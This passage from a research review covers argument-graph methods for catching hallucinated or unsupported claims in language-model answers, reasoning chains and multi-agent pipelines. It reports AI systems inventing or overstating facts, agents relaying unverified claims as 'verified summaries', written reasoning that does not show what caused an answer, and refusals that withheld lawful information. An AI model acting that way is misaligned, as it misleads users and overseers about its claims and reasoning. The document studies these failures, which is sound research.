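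"The piers are in good condition" has the opposite problem. The missing-premise check flags it even though it repeats the report and needs no further reason. A faithful summary may consist almost entirely of such statements. Flagging only the statements at the end of each chain of reasons would not solve this, because it would flag every true fact the writer cites along with the invented cracks.

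The missing-premise check can still be useful for judging explanations. *PaperTrail* (2026) mentions a study of medical question answering that looked for missing premises and inconsistent relations in the argument graphs of explanations. A doctor may reasonably want an explanation for a correct answer, but a program that finds an explanation has not shown that the answer is correct.

### Which claims need a source?

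A source check also raises false alarms, because some statements are not supposed to come from the source. For example, an inspection report that makes no recommendation neither entails nor contradicts "The city should replace the bridge." Under the strict rule, this sentence would make the whole answer fail, even if the facts were right and replacement was a sensible conclusion. Argument mining could help by labelling proposals, value judgments and factual claims, as Park and Cardie did for online comments, so that only the factual claims go to the source check.

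*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in defining hallucination in peer reviews. A reviewer's claim is hallucinated if the submitted paper contradicts it or does not support it, unless the claim is an opinion. SubstanReview has nearly the opposite scope, because it requires evidence only for opinions.

To create enough examples, the researchers had a language model insert errors into human-written reviews from two machine learning conferences. The errors include wrong numbers, exaggerations and false comparisons. The table shows how accurately different programs detected them in reviews from NeurIPS 2024:

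| Program | Whole reviews | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model trained on general text | 52% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 58% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on these errors | 90% | 94% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that general checkers confuse unsupported claims with legitimate criticism. One likely reason is that many criticisms are about something missing from the paper. No single passage can entail "the authors did not compare their method with earlier ones", so a program that looks for a matching passage will struggle to confirm it.

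The researchers also tested their programs on real errors. Two experts read 1,161 reviews and found hallucinations in only 20. The false alarms in this table are calculated from the published error rates:

| Program | Hallucinations found | False alarms | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 of 20 | 252 | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 of 20 | 337 | 5% |
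| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 of 20 | 3 | 85% |

Lin and colleagues emphasise that the fine-tuned model found every hallucination and narrowed the set of reviews to 272. But Claude Opus 4.7, with no special training, missed only three hallucinations and raised almost no false alarms, so it would be more useful for most conferences. This weakens their case that checking reviews requires specialised models, although 20 hallucinations are too few to compare detection rates precisely.

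In a separate test, experts inspected 200 of the fine-tuned model's flags and confirmed 11. Some of the false alarms occurred when reviewers had faithfully repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper they were reviewing.

These results show the value of checking facts against the paper, but they don't show that an argument mining program could pick out the facts. The evidence from other fields is also limited. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical answers, used a language model to remove sentences without a checkable clinical claim, then judged the rest. The filter kept 658 of the 674 sentences by Claude Opus 5, so it barely changed which of that model's sentences were judged.

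Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose a different criterion for legal answers: a claim needs checking if whether it is true would plausibly affect what the user does, such as which court they go to or whether they consult a lawyer. "You have 30 days to appeal" meets this test, but "deadlines can vary" usually does not. An argument graph only partly shows these consequences. A deadline may be the most important statement in an answer even if no other statement depends on it.

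### Which claims should a checker start with?

People checking generated text may not have time to verify every claim. They can use an argument graph to find the claims that support the most others and check those first. Suppose the answer about the bridge also says that it opened in 1962. The claims that the bridge is unsafe and that the city should replace it both depend on the claim about the cracks. Only one claim depends on the bridge being unsafe, and none depends on the opening date, so a checker would start with the cracks.

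The checks described above do not make this distinction. HallDetect gives every claim the same weight, and Eliav and colleagues' procedure rejects an answer if any part fails, so a wrong opening date would count as much as invented cracks.

Neither team tested the proposal to rank claims by what depends on them, and it relies on the part of argument mining that is hardest to automate. Stab and Gurevych's program, for example, often attached a distant premise directly to the main claim. If it did this to the statement about the cracks, only one other statement would seem to depend on that statement, and it would tie in the ranking with the statement about safety.

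Counting also ignores whether a claim has other support. If the answer had added that the bridge is too narrow for buses, that might be reason enough to replace it even without the cracks. Logic-based methods can account for such independent reasons.

Taranukhin and Shwartz propose weighting legal claims by the harm an error could do. Deadlines and eligibility for benefits would have a high weight, and background statements a low one. The error rate for an answer would be

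weighted error = (total weight of the claims that fail) / (total weight of all the claims)

Suppose an answer contains four correct background statements, each with a weight of 1, and a wrong deadline with a weight of 5. Then 20% of the claims are wrong, but the weighted error is 5/9, or 56%. The researchers have not yet tested whether such weights match the harm that users suffer. A program could also combine the two rankings, since a premise deserves more attention if a high-risk conclusion depends on it.

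### When a true premise does not justify the conclusion

Suppose a bridge inspection report says that two piers have cracks but gives no other details about them. One model writes that, because of the cracks, engineers should examine the piers before heavy lorries use the bridge again. Another writes that the cracks will make the bridge collapse within a year. A strict source check rejects both conclusions because neither appears in the report. With an argument graph, a program could check the premise about the cracks against the report, then judge separately whether it justifies each conclusion. Researchers have applied similar checks to the steps in models' reasoning.

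Zhang and colleagues tested the second part of this idea, though without argument mining. They gave 14 language models 222 synthetic clinical questions and relevant sections from four guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. The models had to follow each claim with an exact quote from a guideline. A program checked that the quotes were genuine, and another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged whether they fully supported the claims. Each quote is a stated premise, so the study shows how often a real and relevant premise fails to support the whole claim.

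The table gives results for six of the models, as percentages of all their claims:

| Model | With a genuine quote | Fully supported by the quotes | Fully supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
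| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

A check for missing premises would pass nearly all of Claude Opus 5's claims, but the quotes offered as support fully supported only 37% of them. In one case, the model wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy. The quote recommended the aspirin but did not mention the twelfth week.

Most of these claims were not hallucinations. For the last column, DeepSeek looked for the missing evidence in the guideline sections that the model had read, and the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85%. The model had usually drawn on the guidelines but quoted too little of them. Its long sentences partly explain this, but it also did worse than GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length. Most models improved when the prompt explicitly required the quotes to support every point.

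Across all 14 models, the quotes did not fully support 3,145 of 7,049 quoted claims. In 2,725 cases the claim added a detail that was not in the quote, as with the aspirin. In the other 420, or 6% of the quoted claims, the claim overstated the quote. A model might turn "should" into "must", extend advice for people with diabetes to all patients, or present an association as a cause. These overstatements are the closest to an insufficient reason, because the quote is relevant but too weak or too narrow to support the claim.

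Two of the researchers independently judged the support for 70 claims, and their agreement with DeepSeek was high (κ of 0.86 and 0.81). This is encouraging for the overall verdicts, but it does not show how reliably DeepSeek distinguished overstatements from added details. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) also proposes replacing a yes-or-no verdict with different kinds of support.

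The study also did not test the hardest part of argument mining, which is working out which premise belongs to which claim. The required format made these links explicit by placing each quote directly after its claim. In ordinary prose, a checker would first have to find the links, and its mistakes would carry over into its judgments of support.

A legal conclusion can be wrong even when the source contains almost the same words. Taranukhin and Shwartz imagine a user who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. A model answers yes and cites a real federal rule that sets a 30-day limit for appeals, but another part of the rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A check that compares the answer with the cited text could pass it.

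One proposal is to treat legal hallucination as a failure of *legal warrant*. Unlike Toulmin's warrant, this is a relation between three things, W(c, a, k), where c is the claim, a is the legal authority offered for it and k is the context, including the place, date and stage of the case. The relation holds only if the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is still in force and has the legal status the answer gives it. A dissenting opinion, for example, may support a claim word for word without being binding law.

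In an argument graph, the exception for federal agencies is an undercutting attack. It leaves the 30-day rule intact but blocks the inference from the rule to this user's deadline. A checker can detect the attack only if it also retrieves the exception. *The Warrant Gap* identifies a related problem in fact-checking, where a passage seems to support a claim but context that the checker does not have defeats it. The paper's method does not solve this problem.

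Taranukhin and Shwartz tested their scheme on six legal questions. For each, they wrote three answers by hand: one that applied a standard rule, one that refused to help and one that gave only what the law supported. All 18 answers passed the checks for source existence and relevance, but five of the six standard-rule answers failed the test of legal warrant. The refusals contained no false legal claims, but the researchers marked them inadequate because they withheld information that the law supported. Because the researchers wrote the answers to display these faults, the pilot shows that the labels can distinguish the faults, but not how often they occur in real systems.

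## Does tracing premises expose errors in a model's own reasoning?

Language models often write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before answering a question. Each step can be a premise for later ones, so a program can turn the chain into an argument graph by finding which earlier steps each step depends on. This is simpler in one respect than finding links in an essay, because the program only has to search earlier steps.

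With such a graph, a checker can check each step against only its premises and trace a mistake to the later steps that depend on it. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) tested both uses on math problems in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*.

### What counts as a premise of a step

Let sᵢ be a step and Pᵢ a set of earlier steps. F(sᵢ | Pᵢ) is 1 if a checker can tell from Pᵢ alone whether sᵢ is right, and 0 if not. Pᵢ is the premise set of sᵢ if it meets two conditions:

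F(sᵢ | Pᵢ) = 1

F(sᵢ | Pᵢ without sⱼ) = 0 for every sⱼ in Pᵢ

The first condition means that the premises are enough to verify the step. The second means that none of them can be removed.

Suppose a repair crew has £1,000 and buys 6 steel plates at £80 each and 5 tins of paint at £20 each. Asked how much money is left, a model writes four steps:

| Step | Premises | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The plates cost 6 × £80 = £460 | The question only | Error made in this step |
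| 2. The paint costs 5 × £20 = £100 | The question only | Correct |
| 3. Together they cost £460 + £100 = £560 | Steps 1 and 2 | Inherited error |
| 4. The crew has £1,000 − £560 = £440 left | Step 3 | Inherited error |

The plates really cost £480, so the crew has £420 left. Steps 3 and 4 contain no mistake of their own, but both depend on the wrong price.

More than one set of steps can meet both conditions. A checker could also verify step 4 from steps 1 and 2 together, but not from either one alone. Mukherjee and colleagues want the steps that step 4 uses directly, which here means step 3.

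They compared two ways of finding premises. In the first, a language model reads the chain up to a step and lists all of that step's premises at once. In the second, it judges each earlier step separately. A seven-step chain takes seven questions with the first method and 21 with the second. The pairwise method was also less accurate. On correct solutions to school-level problems, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.91 when it listed the premises together and 0.86 when it judged pairs. When judging pairs, it often accepted indirect premises, which in the example would mean linking step 1 straight to step 4.

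The whole program works as follows:

1. A language model lists the premises of every step.
2. The model checks each step for mathematical errors, without seeing the rest of the chain.
3. The model checks whether the step is logically consistent with its premises, and sees no other steps.
4. The program follows the links. If a step passed both checks but has a faulty premise, the program marks it as an *accumulation error*, which is an inherited one.

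In the example, step 1 fails the second stage. Step 3 passes because £460 plus £100 is £560, and the program marks it only because of its link to step 1. Step 4 inherits the error from step 3.

Missing a premise does more harm than including an unnecessary one. If the program misses the link from step 1 to step 3, the checker lacks the source of the £460 and may reject a valid addition. If it accepts the addition, the inherited error goes undetected in step 3 and then in step 4. An unnecessary link from step 2 to step 4 only gives the checker an extra line to process. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore care most about recall. But an unnecessary link can do harm when the extra premise is wrong. If the program linked step 1 to step 2, it would mark the correct price of the paint as an inherited error.

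### Results on mathematics problems

The PERL test set contains 607 solutions by Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) to problems from four sources. GSM8K has school-level word problems, MATH has competition problems, and Orca-Math and MetaMathQA are training collections. About a third of the solutions reached the right answer and a third did not. For the remaining third, GPT-4o inserted errors into correct solutions and adjusted the later steps to match.

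OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and disagreed with four of its premise labels and five of its error labels. The table gives F1 for finding premises, with all premises listed at once:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | Orca-Math | MetaMathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
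| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The three best models found between 89% and 98% of the premises. Their precision was lower, between 69% and 86%, so most of their mistakes were including unnecessary premises, which is less harmful than missing necessary ones.

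Mukherjee and colleagues report that checking each reasoning step against its premises raised error-detection accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. The baseline was a model that saw the whole chain so far and labelled each step as correct, wrong or inheriting an error. The detailed results vary more widely. Qwen 2.5 72B gained 17 points on GSM8K, while the smallest Llama model lost 5 on MATH.

Most of the benefit came from inherited errors, as the results for GSM8K solutions with wrong answers show:

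| Model and method | Correct steps recognised | Errors made in the step | Inherited errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, whole chain | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, whole chain | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, premises | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

Mukherjee and colleagues think the models do better because irrelevant steps no longer distract them. That may be part of the reason, but the baseline model also has to recognise inherited errors itself, while the premise method finds them with a fixed rule. A fairer baseline would show the model the whole chain and then apply the same rule.

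The method also raises more false alarms. On MATH solutions with the right answer, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.6% with the whole chain to 91.8% with premises only. This drop carries little weight in PERL because two thirds of its solutions are flawed. Based on GPT-4o's scores on genuinely right and wrong solutions, if 90% of a model's MATH solutions were right, its average accuracy in checking them would be about 94% with the whole chain and 90% with premises only. The premise method therefore makes most sense for solutions that there is already reason to doubt.

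### Premises that are only probably right

A program can also deal with inherited errors by discarding any step it has found to be wrong. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, developed a method called ARES that does this with probabilities. The score of a step is

τ = Σ P(step follows from S) × P(S)

where S is a possible set of earlier statements to trust, and the sum covers all such sets. Suppose that the checker gives step 1 of the example a 20% chance of being right and is certain of step 2. Step 3 follows if the checker trusts both, but not without step 1, so its score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. Step 4 depends on step 3 and gets 0.2 as well. The number of possible sets doubles with every statement, so ARES estimates the sum from a random sample.

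On artificial chains built to contain inherited errors, ARES had a macro F1 of 0.90 with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.63 for the same model when it judged whole chains. On two collections of more natural reasoning, the advantage nearly disappeared. ARES and judging whole chains both scored 0.64 on the first. On the second, ARES scored 0.71, compared with 0.70 for checking each step against everything before it. The ARES paper explains that these collections contain few inherited errors and don't always label them.

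### Reasoning outside mathematics

Some factual questions have almost as clear a structure as arithmetic. To find the birthplace of a bridge's designer, for example, a model first has to identify the designer. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) tested nine models on 2,417 such questions. When the models received the correct steps and only had to link them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each had an F1 of 0.99.

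Building the whole graph from the question was harder. Claude recovered 92% of the links for two-step questions and 81% for four-step questions, while Llama 3.1 70B dropped from 78% to 34%. A checker that receives a written chain doesn't have to invent the steps, so the first result is closer to its task. But these questions came with paragraphs containing the facts needed to answer them, whereas ordinary reasoning often relies on things nobody has written down.

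A premise set made up only of earlier steps can't include such unstated facts. *VeriCoT* (2025), which checks reasoning with formal logic, tries to supply them. When a step neither follows from the earlier statements nor contradicts them, a language model looks for further premises in the context or in common sense, such as "a father is a parent". The system keeps only those consistent with what it has already established. These premises can still be false, as can the warrants that programs write for human arguments.

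The problem is harder in medical reasoning. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often different methods found the first wrong step in a flawed chain of reasoning. Their mathematics test used GSM8K solutions in which people had marked the errors, and their medical test used chains with inserted errors.

| Model | Mathematics, whole chain | Mathematics, premises | Medicine, whole chain | Medicine, premises |
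|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 45.9% | 58.0% | 17.8% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 65.7% | 68.6% | 27.1% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 44.9% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.6% | 63.8% | 11.6% | 17.8% |

In mathematics, the premise method helped the two Qwen models and slightly hurt the other two. The whole-chain figures for mathematics come from a public leaderboard, so small differences may reflect test conditions. In medicine, the premise method helped three of the four models but never found more than 36% of the first errors. DeepSeek did better with the whole chain, though it also rejected two thirds of the flawless medical chains.

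Wang and colleagues argue that checking a step only against what comes before it can miss the origin of an error. A doubtful diagnosis may look reasonable given the symptoms, and the problem becomes clear only when the recommended treatment makes no sense. Their method therefore also checks whether each step is a valid basis for the next one, and rewrites suspicious steps to see if the inconsistency disappears. It found 27% to 42% of the first errors in medicine, but accepted fewer flawless chains than the premise method with every model.

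A model may fail to repair its answer even after the origin of the error is found. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied long chains of reasoning about internet technical standards. When the questions contained false statements, key false claims tended to reappear later in the reasoning, and reflecting on them often made the models more confident. Editing flawed chains at the point where the false claim entered reversed the hallucinated outcome in only 22.5% of cases. A model may therefore return to its earlier conclusion after a correction, whereas a person who corrects the price of the plates will recalculate steps 3 and 4.

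A program that treats every step built on a mistake as wrong can also reject a sound answer. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that when a model can backtrack, a later step may correct an earlier mistake.

### Showing people the premise tree

A person can use the graph to inspect the reasoning instead of relying on the program's verdicts. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a tool published that March. ReasonDiag displays a chain as a tree of premises and conclusions, using Mukherjee and colleagues' all-at-once method to find the premises. It then searches the web for evidence about factual claims and translates the other steps into formal logic to test whether they follow from their premises. Red lines connect each suspected error to the steps that depend on it.

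A mathematics student in the user study examined a wrong answer that the model had reached after 97 steps. She followed the red lines back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing that digit. Another participant traced an answer about baseball to a statistic the model had introduced with "I'm not sure". In later steps, the model treated the number as established without having found any new evidence for it.

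Sixteen people used the tool on these two chains and rated it on a seven-point scale. On average, they gave it 6.25 for locating errors, 6.06 for diagnosing them, and 5.44 for how clearly the overview showed errors spreading. One complained that when many lines crossed, it became impossible to tell which steps were connected. Another found that working out the cause of an error still took a fair amount of reasoning. The ratings show that people liked the tool, but the study had no comparison group reading plain text, so it did not establish whether the tool helped people find more errors.

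The tool's automatic checks were also unreliable. On 13 long chains with 1,171 checkable sentences, they found 80% of the errors on average, compared with 66% for GPT-5 with a simple prompt. But their precision was only 0.31, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5, and their F1 was 0.39, compared with 0.47. One reason for the false alarms is that the logic test rejects any step with an unstated assumption. Another is error propagation, which caused 44% of them: a few wrongly flagged early steps led the program to flag many later ones.

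Chen and colleagues accept the false alarms because checking a flagged step takes less time than searching the whole chain for an error the program missed. With the tree, a user who clears one early step can also dismiss the flags that depend on it. The researchers have not tested the tool on less structured material such as legal arguments, where it is often unclear what counts as an error.

### Unsupported claims passed between agents

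The uncertain baseball statistic came to be treated as fact within a single chain. The same thing can happen when several *agents*, programs built on language models, work in sequence and each sees only the previous one's text. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (November 2026), Cao and Dou measured how claims change in such a sequence. They passed claims that Wikipedia evidence neither supported nor contradicted through five agents. Every agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, but none had evidence to verify it with.

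The researchers repeated the test with a record attached to each claim, listing its support status, source, evidence and history. An entailment model compared the final text with the original claim:

| After five agents | Same meaning as the original | Share of statements that were unsupported additions |
|---|---|---|
| Same model throughout, text only | 62.7% | 31% |
| Same model throughout, with record | 97.0% | 2% |
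| Five different models, text only | 31.3% | 59% |
| Five different models, with record | 95.7% | 3% |

The record kept the claims stable but did not make them better supported. It is useful because it lets a later agent or a person see that a claim never had evidence. Without it, the claim would look the same as a checked premise in an argument graph.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the record made the difference. Agents with the record also had to return the claim in a separate field of a fixed format, which may have made them more likely to copy it. Cao and Dou used small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested only one order of the mixed sequence, so the size of the effect in current systems is uncertain.

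### Is the written reasoning how the model reached its answer?

A premise graph represents the argument a model wrote. If the premises are true and each step follows, the conclusion is justified however the model reached it. But the graph is much weaker evidence of what caused the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites tests in which reordering multiple-choice options lowered models' accuracy by up to 36%, yet their explanations never mentioned the order.

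Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's answer depends on its written steps by checking whether an error in one step spreads to the answer. They took correct solutions by Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), changed one step to make it wrong, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. On GSM8K, the error led to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases, and in 94.5% the model reached the right answer without commenting on the error. The error spread in 22% of cases on a test of general knowledge and 41% on a set of harder reasoning problems.

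GSM8K is also one of the sources that Mukherjee and colleagues used. In the repair example, a model might write £460 for the plates and then, without explanation, add £480 and £100 to reach the correct answer. A premise check would correctly flag that the addition doesn't match step 1, but this mismatch wouldn't mean the answer was wrong.

The text of a model's reasoning also doesn't reliably show which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Du, Hoyle and colleagues had models continue their solutions 50 times from each step and measured how often they reached the same answer. In one solution, two steps both began with a question about whether there was an error. The first didn't change the chance of reaching that answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models identified the important steps from the text more accurately than a simple baseline,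 but fell well short of the best achievable accuracy.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compares the support a model gives for its answer with the steps the answer depends on. Models' uncertainty tended to be higher when their answers relied more on steps outside the stated support, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. But this reliance was not consistently related to whether the answers were correct, so it is not a dependable way to find wrong answers.

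## Can an argument graph decide which generated claims to reject?

A person can use an argument graph to trace errors and choose what to check. If the graph records attacks as well as support, a program can also use it to calculate which statements to accept or reject. Several researchers have proposed using these calculations to find false claims in machine-written text.

### Attack and defence

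In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung modeled argumentation as a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. Each node in his graphs can stand for a whole argument, including the step from premise to conclusion. An undercutting attack, which is hard to represent in a graph of claims and premises, is then an attack on that node.

Suppose there are three arguments about the bridge:

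- A: The bridge is unsafe, because inspectors found cracks in two piers.
- B: The cracks are only in the coating, so they do not make the bridge unsafe.
- C: Drilled samples show cracks deep in the concrete, so they are not only in the coating.

Suppose argument B attacks argument A, and argument C attacks B. A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks another. It *defends* an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is *admissible*. Here {A, C} is admissible because C attacks A's only attacker, while {A} is not because nothing in it attacks B.

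A program called a solver can find the acceptable arguments by first accepting every argument that has no attacker. It then rejects whatever those arguments attack, ignores the rejected arguments and repeats. With only A and B in the graph, it accepts B and rejects A. When C is added, the solver accepts C, rejects B and then accepts A, which C has *reinstated*.

Some conflicts can't be resolved this way. If B also attacked C, every argument would have an attacker, and the solver would leave all three undecided. This cautious result is called *grounded*. A solver can instead look for the largest admissible sets, known as *preferred* sets. In this example they are {A, C} and {B}, and the user has to decide whether appearing in one of them is enough for an argument to be accepted.

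Dung's framework accepts any argument that has no attacker, which is its main limitation for finding unsupported claims. It tests whether a claim withstands the objections recorded in the graph, not whether the claim has support. If nothing in the graph attacked "The bridge is no longer safe", the framework would accept it even with no reason given.

### Adding weights

Weighted versions include support and give each argument a starting score between 0 and 1. A common rule, DF-QuAD, first combines the strengths of all the attackers, and separately those of all the supporters:

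F(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁) × … × (1 − vₙ)

If there are none, F is 0. With a starting score v₀, combined attack a and combined support s, the final strength is

v₀ − v₀ × (a − s) if a ≥ s

v₀ + (1 − v₀) × (s − a) if s > a

Suppose that the claim "the bridge is unsafe" starts at 0.5. The cracks support it with a score of 0.8, and a successful load test attacks it with 0.6. The table shows what happens as the debate continues:

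| Argument added | Strength of the cracks argument | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| "The cracks are only in the coating" (0.9), attacking the cracks argument | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Drilled samples (0.9), attacking the coating objection | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The samples restore most of the claim's strength, but not all of it.

Weights can also account for a claim having independent reasons. Suppose that "the city should replace the bridge" starts at 0.5 and is supported by two reasons, that the bridge is unsafe (0.8) and that it is too narrow for buses (0.7). The claim's strength rises to 0.97. If the safety reason drops to 0, the claim's strength falls only to 0.85.

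Other rules give different numbers. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* gives the example of a debate where the claim that a carbon tax reduces emissions starts at 0.7, with one supporter at 0.8 and one attacker at 0.6. The paper's quadratic energy rule raises the claim to 0.712, while DF-QuAD would raise it to 0.76. Under both rules, a claim with no supporters or attackers keeps its starting score. The starting score matters a great deal, but the text rarely contains one, so a language model usually has to supply it.

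### Letting a model argue both sides

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) used language models to build such graphs and judge whether claims were true. In the simplest version, a model writes one argument for the claim and one against it, then scores both. DF-QuAD calculates the claim's strength, and the system calls the claim true if that strength is above 0.5. A larger version adds an argument for and an argument against each of those two arguments.

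The claim's starting score is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's confidence in the claim. If the score starts at 0.5 and there is one argument on each side, the calculation only determines which argument scored higher.

The researchers tested seven models on 500 claims from each of three sets, which covered common misconceptions, multi-step reasoning and medical exam questions. Half of the claims were true. They also tested GPT-4o on the medical claims, which makes 22 pairings of model and dataset. The averages below give each pairing equal weight, and the argument-based results are for the simplest version:

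| Method | Average accuracy | GPT-4o, medical claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the claim is true | 67.3% | 85% |
| Reason step by step, then answer | 68.9% | 85% |
| Ask only for a confidence score | 66.4% | 82% |
| Two arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | 61.0% | 74% |
| Two arguments, claim starts at the model's confidence | 66.7% | 83% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs comparably to step-by-step reasoning. This is roughly true when the calculation includes the model's own confidence, but the method is then almost no more accurate than that confidence alone. When the calculation used only the arguments, the method did worse than asking the model directly in 21 of the 22 pairings.

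The stronger case for the method is that people can see and change what produced the verdict. In one example, the system wrongly rejected a claim because of a fallacious attacking argument, and lowering that argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5 corrected the verdict. DF-QuAD also guarantees that raising the score of an argument on the claim's side never weakens the claim, a guarantee that a written chain of thought lacks. However, the graph doesn't explain why the model gave the bad argument 0.9.

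Later systems are designed to improve the arguments or their scores. In *MArgE*, Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had three small models write arguments, merged similar ones and used GPT-4o-mini to score them for relevance, factuality and ambiguity. They report significantly better accuracy than single models, including GPT-4o-mini, and than earlier argumentative systems. A separate scorer can limit the influence of invented arguments. In their main example, two of the nine arguments scored only 0.05.

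Freedman, Dejl and colleagues trained the scorer in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026). If a true claim gets a strength of 0.6, training adjusts the argument scores to bring the claim's strength closer to 1. The system has a third verdict, "uncertain", for strengths between 1/3 and 2/3. On 750 claims divided evenly among the three verdicts, training raised accuracy from 58.5% to 67.7%. The same underlying model, Qwen3 8B, reached 65.9% when fine-tuned to answer directly. On 1,746 real-world claims, the trained scorer had a balanced accuracy of 46.0%, compared with 48.5% for the best direct method and 33% for guessing.

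The training also made the scores less useful as explanations. In a separate test, GPT-5 wrote arguments in descending order of quality. The untrained model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with that order, compared with 0.71 for the most accurate trained scorer. Additional training on ranking and consistency raised the correlation to 0.92, but accuracy on the 750 claims fell back to 58.4%.

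In this system, the model writes its arguments from memory rather than from retrieved evidence. That may be enough for common misconceptions, but it won't determine whether inspectors found cracks in a particular bridge. Without the inspection report, a model can write a plausible argument for either answer.

### Checking a claim against related beliefs

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced *belief tree propagation* in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation*. The method tests whether a model's confidence in a statement fits its confidence in related statements. It generates these by splitting the statement into parts, writing premises that support or contradict it, or writing corrected versions of it, and can repeat the process for each new statement. For premises and corrections, an entailment model works out the logical relations between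 statements.

The method treats the language model's confidence as unreliable evidence. On labelled biographical statements, the model's confidence was at least 0.9 for 65% of the true statements and 32% of the false ones. It was below 0.2 for 12% of the true statements and 30% of the false ones.

Suppose that the model has a confidence of only 0.1 in the true statement "Deep cracks can weaken a pier". If true and false are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the statement is true is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.30), or 0.29. The program then adds two statements. One follows from the original, "Damage can weaken a pier", and gets a confidence of 0.95. The other contradicts it, "Cracks never weaken a pier", and gets 0.1. The program compares how well the two possibilities explain all three scores:

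Original true: 0.12 × 0.65 × 0.30 = 0.0234

Original false: 0.30 × 0.485 × 0.21 = 0.0306

The method assumes that if the original is false, each added statement is equally likely to be true or false, so 0.485 and 0.21 are averages. The probability that the original is true rises to 0.0234/(0.0234 + 0.0306), or 0.43. Another pair of statements with the same scores would raise it to 0.59, which would reverse the model's first judgment.

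Hou and colleagues measured how often the program rated a random hallucinated statement as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would give 50%. On science texts, with GPT-3.5 as the model, the full method scored 79.1%, compared with 75.5% for the model's confidence alone. SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistencies between repeated answers, scored 77.4%. On biographies, SelfCheckGPT scored 82.6% and the full method 80.7%.

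The generated premises are the part of this method closest to argument mining, but on their own they made the results worse. With only premises in the tree, the score on science texts was 70.2%, compared with 75.5% for confidence alone and 77.4% with only corrected versions. The combination scored highest, so premises may still help alongside the other statements. However, the method relies on the model's errors being inconsistent. If a model has a consistent misconception, the related statements may all reflect it.

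### From a mined graph to a solver

*ARGUS* (Caputo, Greco and La Cava, 2026) extracts arguments from an existing text instead of generating new ones. The tool uses language models for the usual argument mining steps, then passes the resulting graph to a solver called Aspartix, which returns sets of statements that a reader can accept together. Users can correct the output of each stage or skip a stage. The paper describes the tool but does not test the accuracy of its verdicts.

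For the invented sentence about cracks, a correct graph would have three components, two support links and no attacks. Without attacks, the solver would accept every component, including the claim about cracks. This problem is likely to be common, because generated answers often argue for only one side and attacks are rare even in student essays.

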